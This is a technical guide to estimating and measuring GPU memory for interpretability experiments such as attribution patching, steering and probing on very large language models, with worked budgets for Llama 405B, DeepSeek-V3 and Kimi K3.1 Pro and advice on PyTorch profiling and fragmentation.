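The choices depend on one another, so it helps to make them in this order:

1. Choose the experiment, which determines the items that take up memory.
2. Choose the sites to capture, edit or score.
3. Set the number of tokens, counting every prompt in the batch and every generated token.
4. Choose the precision of the weights, and check that the format has a backward pass if the experiment needs gradients.
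5. Choose how to split the model, then recalculate everything for the fullest GPU.
6. Add activation checkpointing if the total is still too high.

When a budget exceeds the available memory, the changes at the end of the list have the smallest drawbacks. Checkpointing makes runs slower and requires some care with hooks, and a different split takes programming effort. Lower precision changes the model under study, and using fewer tokens or sites changes the research question.

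The formulas leave out communication buffers, the GPU driver's own memory and gaps between tensors. A reasonable starting margin is 10% of each GPU's memory, which is 8 GB on an H100, 14 GB on an H200 and 29 GB on a B300.

### Attribution patching on Llama 405B with eight H100s

This budget assumes FP8 weights, one 2,048-token prompt, scores for the residual stream at every layer, and donor values in CPU memory. The software has to convert the FP8 weights to bf16 as it uses them, because the usual FP8 kernels may not support a backward pass.

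| Per GPU | Tensor parallelism | With sequence parallelism | Tensor parallelism and checkpointing | Whole layers on each GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 50.7 GB | 50.7 GB | 50.7 GB | 51.0 GB |
| Unpacked weights | 0.8 GB | 0.8 GB | 0.8 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Stored activations | 26.0 GB | 11.2 GB | 8.7 GB | 11.4 GB |
| Gradient and scoring | 0.7 GB | 0.1 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| **Left of 80 GB** | **1.8 GB** | **17.2 GB** | **19.1 GB** | **15.2 GB** |

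The last column assumes that the software unpacks one matrix at a time.

Plain tensor parallelism fits by calculation but will probably run out of memory in practice, because the driver's context and the communication buffers also need space. The context alone takes 100 to 1,000 MiB per process, according to Lyceum's *memory profiling pytorch*.

The next table gives the longest prompt that fits if stored activations take all the memory left by the weights. These are upper limits because they leave no room for workspace or a safety margin.

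| Layout | Stored per token per GPU | 8 × H100, FP8 | 8 × H200, bf16 | 8 × B200, bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 12.7 MB | 2,300 | 3,100 | 6,200 |
| Whole layers on each GPU | 5.6 MB | 5,200 | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| Tensor and sequence parallelism | 5.5 MB | 5,300 | 7,200 | 14,300 |
| Tensor parallelism, checkpointing | 4.2 MB | 6,900 | 9,400 | 18,600 |
| Whole layers, checkpointing | 0.87 MB | 33,000 | 45,000 | 89,000 |
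| Tensor and sequence parallelism, checkpointing | 0.56 MB | 52,000 | 71,000 | 140,000 |

The differences within a column come from the layer inputs that plain tensor parallelism copies onto every GPU, not from total memory, since every layout uses the same eight GPUs. Checkpointing has to keep these copies, which make up 98% of what remains, so it only triples the limit. Sequence parallelism avoids the copies, so checkpointing raises the limit almost tenfold.

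GPUs can also avoid the copies without full sequence parallelism if each one saves only its share of every layer input and gathers the rest before the rerun. Korthikanti and colleagues mention this option but decided against it because it adds a communication step to every layer. For attribution, the extra communication looks worthwhile. It would raise the limit on the H100 node from 6,900 tokens to about 47,000, and at 2,048 tokens the transfers would add roughly 0.02 seconds per pass over NVLink.

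Workspace matters more at these lengths. Even with sequence parallelism, each GPU has to assemble the full input to each block, and later a gradient of the same size. At 52,000 tokens these two take 3.4 GB, and the gradients inside the feed-forward block take about 2 GB more. With this workspace and the 10% margin included, about 30,000 tokens is a more realistic limit than 52,000.

The FP8 file may also store the attention and vocabulary matrices in bf16. The weights would then take 60.2 GB per GPU instead of the 50.7 GB calculated from the parameter count, and every limit in the H100 column would fall by about a third.

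### Steering and probing DeepSeek-V3 during long answers

Suppose a researcher steers DeepSeek-V3 at one layer while it generates 16 answers of 30,000 tokens each, and saves the residual stream to train probes. On eight H200s with tensor parallelism, the FP8 weights take 83.9 GB per GPU. With another 14.1 GB kept free as a margin, 43 GB is left on each GPU.

The steering vector takes 14 KB. The KV cache takes 33.7 GB on every GPU, because tensor parallelism can't divide the latent cache. Saving one layer's activations on GPU 0 takes another 6.9 GB, which still fits, but saving the activations of all 61 layers would take 420 GB.

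For each token, one captured layer takes about a fifth as much memory as the whole cache. The number of tokens that fit therefore depends on how many layers the researcher saves and where:

| Captured activations | Memory per token on the fullest GPU | Tokens that fit, all answers together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 KB | 612,000 |
| One layer, on GPU 0 | 85 KB | 508,000 |
| All layers, on GPU 0 | 945 KB | 45,000 |
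| All layers, divided among the eight GPUs | 185 KB | 232,000 |
| All layers, with whole layers on each GPU | 124 KB | 281,000 |
| All layers, moved to CPU memory every 100 steps | 70 KB, plus a 1.4 GB buffer | 592,000 |

Only the last of the all-layer options can hold the 480,000 tokens in this experiment, and it also needs 420 GB of CPU memory. Once the probes exist, a hook can apply the probe to each vector immediately and save only the result. One score per layer takes 244 bytes per token, or 0.12 GB for the whole experiment.

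vLLM's default cache setting would leave only 11.3 GB of each H200 for captures and everything else, enough for one layer but not two.

### One backward pass through Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has not published minimum hardware requirements for Kimi K3, according to Northflank. vLLM's stated minimum is eight GB300s or eight MI355Xs, but that covers only the forward pass. A backward pass on eight B300s looks possible if the software unpacks the 4-bit experts a few at a time.

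Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives loading instructions for the Transformers library that place whole layers on each GPU. The fullest GPU then holds 12 of the 93 layers. The table shows that GPU's memory budget for 2,048 tokens with a checkpoint at every layer.

| Item on the fullest GPU | Efficient software | Wasteful software |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 203 GB | 203 GB |
| Layer inputs, outputs of earlier layer groups and their gradients | 0.8 GB | 0.8 GB |
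| Stored activations of the layer being rerun | 1.3 GB | 14 GB |
| Experts unpacked to bf16 | 4.2 GB | 59.2 GB |
| Scoring | 0.3 GB | 0.3 GB |
| **Total, out of 288 GB** | **210 GB** | **277 GB** |

The weights and layer inputs follow from the published files and dimensions. Two uncertain items account for the 67 GB gap between the columns:

- The linear-attention code may save its state once every 64 tokens or at every token. For one layer, that is the difference between 0.2 GB and 12.9 GB.
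- The code may unpack 64 experts at a time or all 896.

The efficient version leaves 78 GB free, so it may not need checkpointing. Storing all activations takes roughly 110 GB over the whole model, or about 14 GB on the fullest GPU. Checkpointing still protects against the case where the software saves the linear-attention state at every token, because the nine linear-attention layers on that GPU would then need 116 GB for those states alone.

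The other 24 layers use sparse attention, but in a 2,048-token prompt the indexer can select every earlier position, so ordinary attention should give the same result. A researcher could then replace a sparse kernel that has no backward pass with an ordinary one. In longer prompts, a patch may change which positions the indexer selects, and the gradient does not account for that change or for a change of expert.

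The smallest plausible setup is therefore one node of eight B300s, or of eight MI355Xs if the software supports AMD hardware. With the wasteful software, the total exceeds the 259 GB that the 10% margin allows, so the researcher should plan for two B300 nodes.

Two nodes of H200s could work with efficient software, but they would have little spare memory. A user who ran the original K3 this way posted measurements on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. SGLang held 102.75 "GB" of weights on each GPU, which the user considered close to the expected 98 GB. The measured figure is probably in GiB, because the same post gives 7.95 "GB" for a cache of 308,608 tokens, which takes 8.53 GB in decimal units. The weights would then take 110 GB per GPU, 13% more than an even split, and leave 31 GB free. Giving each GPU whole layers would leave about 40 GB free.

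Adding nodes also slows the run. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 in 192 multi-GPU configurations, and communication took 89% of the time on average. The simulations cover inference and include some poor configurations, but the results support keeping the model on one node where possible.

### Measuring the peak

PyTorch keeps the memory of deleted tensors for reuse instead of returning it to the GPU driver. As PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* (2017) explains, NVIDIA's monitoring tool `nvidia-smi` still shows this memory as used, so it can't tell a researcher how much an experiment needs. PyTorch has separate counters:

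| Function in `torch.cuda` | What it measures |
|---|---|
| `max_memory_allocated()` | Memory in tensors at the highest moment |
| `max_memory_reserved()` | The highest total that PyTorch held, including memory kept for reuse |
| `device_memory_used()` | Everything on the GPU now, including memory PyTorch doesn't manage |

The peaks normally cover the whole program, so a high peak during loading can hide the experiment's own. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.memory.max_memory_reserved* recommends calling `reset_peak_memory_stats()` to start a new measurement. For a program that controls all the GPUs, this is enough:

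```python
gpus = range(torch.cuda.device_count())
for i in gpus:
    torch.cuda.reset_peak_memory_stats(i)

run_experiment(prompt)

for i in gpus:
    tensors = torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated(i)
    reserved = torch.cuda.max_memory_reserved(i)
    outside = (torch.cuda.device_memory_used(i)
               - torch.cuda.memory_reserved(i))
    print(i, tensors / 1e9, reserved / 1e9, outside / 1e9)
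```

With tensor parallelism, each GPU usually has its own process, which should report only that GPU's memory use. The GPU with the highest memory use determines whether the experiment fits.

The formulas predict the first number. The third includes the driver's context, the buffers of NCCL (NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs), and memory used by any other program on the same GPU. PyTorch's *Understanding CUDA Memory Usage* (2023) warns that PyTorch's memory tools don't track NCCL's allocations. The researcher should measure after at least one full pass, since some buffers may be allocated only when the GPUs first communicate.

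Another useful counter is `num_alloc_retries` in `torch.cuda.memory_stats()`. It counts the failed memory requests that made PyTorch empty its cache and try again. If the count rises during a run, the experiment is close to the memory limit, even if it still finishes.

To find out which tensors cause the peak, the researcher can record a snapshot:

```python
torch.cuda.memory._record_memory_history(max_entries=100_000)
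run_experiment(prompt)
torch.cuda.memory._dump_snapshot("run.pickle")
```

PyTorch's memory viewer plots the tensors over time and shows the line of code that created each one. If memory use starts higher with each new prompt, something from earlier prompts is still in memory. Each recorded entry takes several kilobytes, so without a limit on entries, a long run can produce a file of many gigabytes.

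### Fragmentation

A run can fail even when the total free memory exceeds the amount requested, because a tensor needs one contiguous block. *When does fragmentation occur in the CUDA caching allocator?* (Yang, 2026) gives an example in which a program allocates eight blocks of 16 MiB, frees them, and then requests four blocks of 32 MiB. PyTorch can't join the old blocks, because each came from a separate request to the driver, so it reserves another 128 MiB and holds twice what the program needs. If the program allocates and frees the large blocks first, PyTorch splits them to make the small ones and reserves no more memory.

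Prompts of different lengths can cause the same problem. Each slightly longer prompt needs slightly larger blocks, which leaves unusable pieces in every layer. Running the longest prompt first helps, and an experiment that needs too much memory then fails immediately.

The more general solution is to set `PYTORCH_ALLOC_CONF=expandable_segments:True` before starting the program. PyTorch then extends one large region of memory instead of making many separate ones, so neighbouring free blocks can merge. The option is still experimental and off by default.

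Expandable segments can't move tensors that are still in use. Yang shows that a long-lived tensor between two free blocks prevents them from merging. Capture hooks can easily create this pattern, since a hook that clones an activation at every layer may leave small long-lived tensors among the temporary ones. Allocating one buffer for all captures before the run, and copying each activation into it, keeps the captured activations together.

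### Predicting the full model from a few layers

Testing a budget on the full model takes many GPUs and a long loading time. A few layers at full width show most of the same behaviour, because a model's layers are largely repetitions of a few types. Over a modest range of prompt lengths, peak memory follows:

**peak = A + B × layers + C × tokens + D × layers × tokens**

A is fixed memory, such as the vocabulary matrices. B is one layer's weights, C is memory per token that doesn't grow with depth, and D is what each layer stores per token. Four runs determine all four values:

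1. Load two layers and measure the peak tensor memory for the complete experiment, with hooks and backward pass, at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.
2. Repeat both runs with three layers.
3. At each length, subtract the two-layer peak from the three-layer peak to find the cost of one more layer.
4. Subtract the 1,024-token cost from the 2,048-token cost and divide by 1,024. The result is D, and the other values follow from the same four measurements.
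5. Put in the full number of layers and the planned prompt length, then add the memory outside PyTorch.
6. If the total is below 90% of the GPU's memory, run the full model, starting with 256 tokens.

Three layers of Llama in bf16 take about 28 GB with the vocabulary matrices, so this test fits on one GPU. An extra layer should add 6.73 GB at 1,024 tokens and 7.09 GB at 2,048. The unrounded difference is 0.3565 GB, which gives 348,160 bytes per token per layer. Other values of D point to particular problems:

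| Bytes per token per layer, Llama on one GPU | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 32,768 | Checkpointing works at every layer |
| 348,160 | Frozen weights and fused operations, as planned |
| 520,192 | Trainable weights, or frozen weights with unfused normalization and SiLU |
| Higher at longer lengths | The software stores the attention weights |

Checking whether the weights have gradients after the backward pass distinguishes the two explanations for the third row. The last row requires another pair of runs at 4,096 tokens.

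With a 4,096-token prompt on the H100 node, using tensor and sequence parallelism, D should be 43,520 bytes on each GPU. The stored activations take 22.5 GB, and the total with weights, unpacking and scoring is about 74 GB. That is below 80 GB but above the 72 GB that the margin allows, so the researcher should either limit the prompt to about 3,700 tokens or use checkpointing.

The small test has to use the same split across GPUs as the full run, because a test on a single GPU doesn't show which activations the software copies. It also has to include every type of layer. The first three layers of DeepSeek-V3 are dense, so a test on those alone would not run any experts. K3.1 Pro needs separate measurements for linear-attention and sparse-attention layers. For MoE models, real weights are better than random ones, because the router affects how many tokens each GPU receives.

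Fragmentation is the main effect that can't be measured on a model with few layers, because the unusable pieces of memory accumulate over many layers. The full-depth run at 256 tokens checks the fixed memory use, and runs at one or two intermediate lengths should follow before the longest prompt. If reserved memory rises faster than tensor memory in these runs, the 10% margin may be too small.

### Finding the cause of an out-of-memory error

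The moment at which a run fails narrows down the possible causes:

| When it fails | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| While loading | The loader unpacks the weights to bf16, stages large files on the GPU, or copies matrices that it should split | Compare tensor memory on each GPU with the file size divided by the number of GPUs |
| At the first backward pass | The weights aren't frozen, checkpointing is off, or the software keeps unpacked weights | Measure D on two and three layers, and look for weight gradients |
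| After many prompts | Hooks keep old activations or graphs, a notebook has attached the same hook twice, or memory is fragmented | Print `memory_allocated()` before each prompt |
| On one GPU only | All captures go to GPU 0, the layers are uneven, one GPU computes the logits, or the first pipeline stage holds several prompts | Compare the peaks of all GPUs |
| Only at long prompts | The software stores attention weights, copies layer inputs on every GPU, or computes logits for every token | Double the prompt length and see whether the extra memory more than doubles |

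When a run fails after many prompts, the printed values can be used to tell a leak from fragmentation. If `memory_allocated()` rises from one prompt to the next, the program is keeping tensors it no longer needs. If allocated memory returns to the same value while reserved memory grows, fragmentation is the more likely cause.

The H200 user's first attempt with K3 shows how to diagnose a loading failure. An early vLLM version used 130 GB per GPU on 16 GPUs and 127 GB on 32. Doubling the number of GPUs should have nearly halved the figure, so the user concluded that the loader was copying a large part of the model onto every GPU. The fast loading option in vLLM's launch command for K3, `--load-format fastsafetensors`, temporarily needed about 33 GB more on each GPU, and the program ran out of memory before loading finished. SGLang loaded the same files on 16 GPUs without this problem, which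 ruled out the files as the cause.
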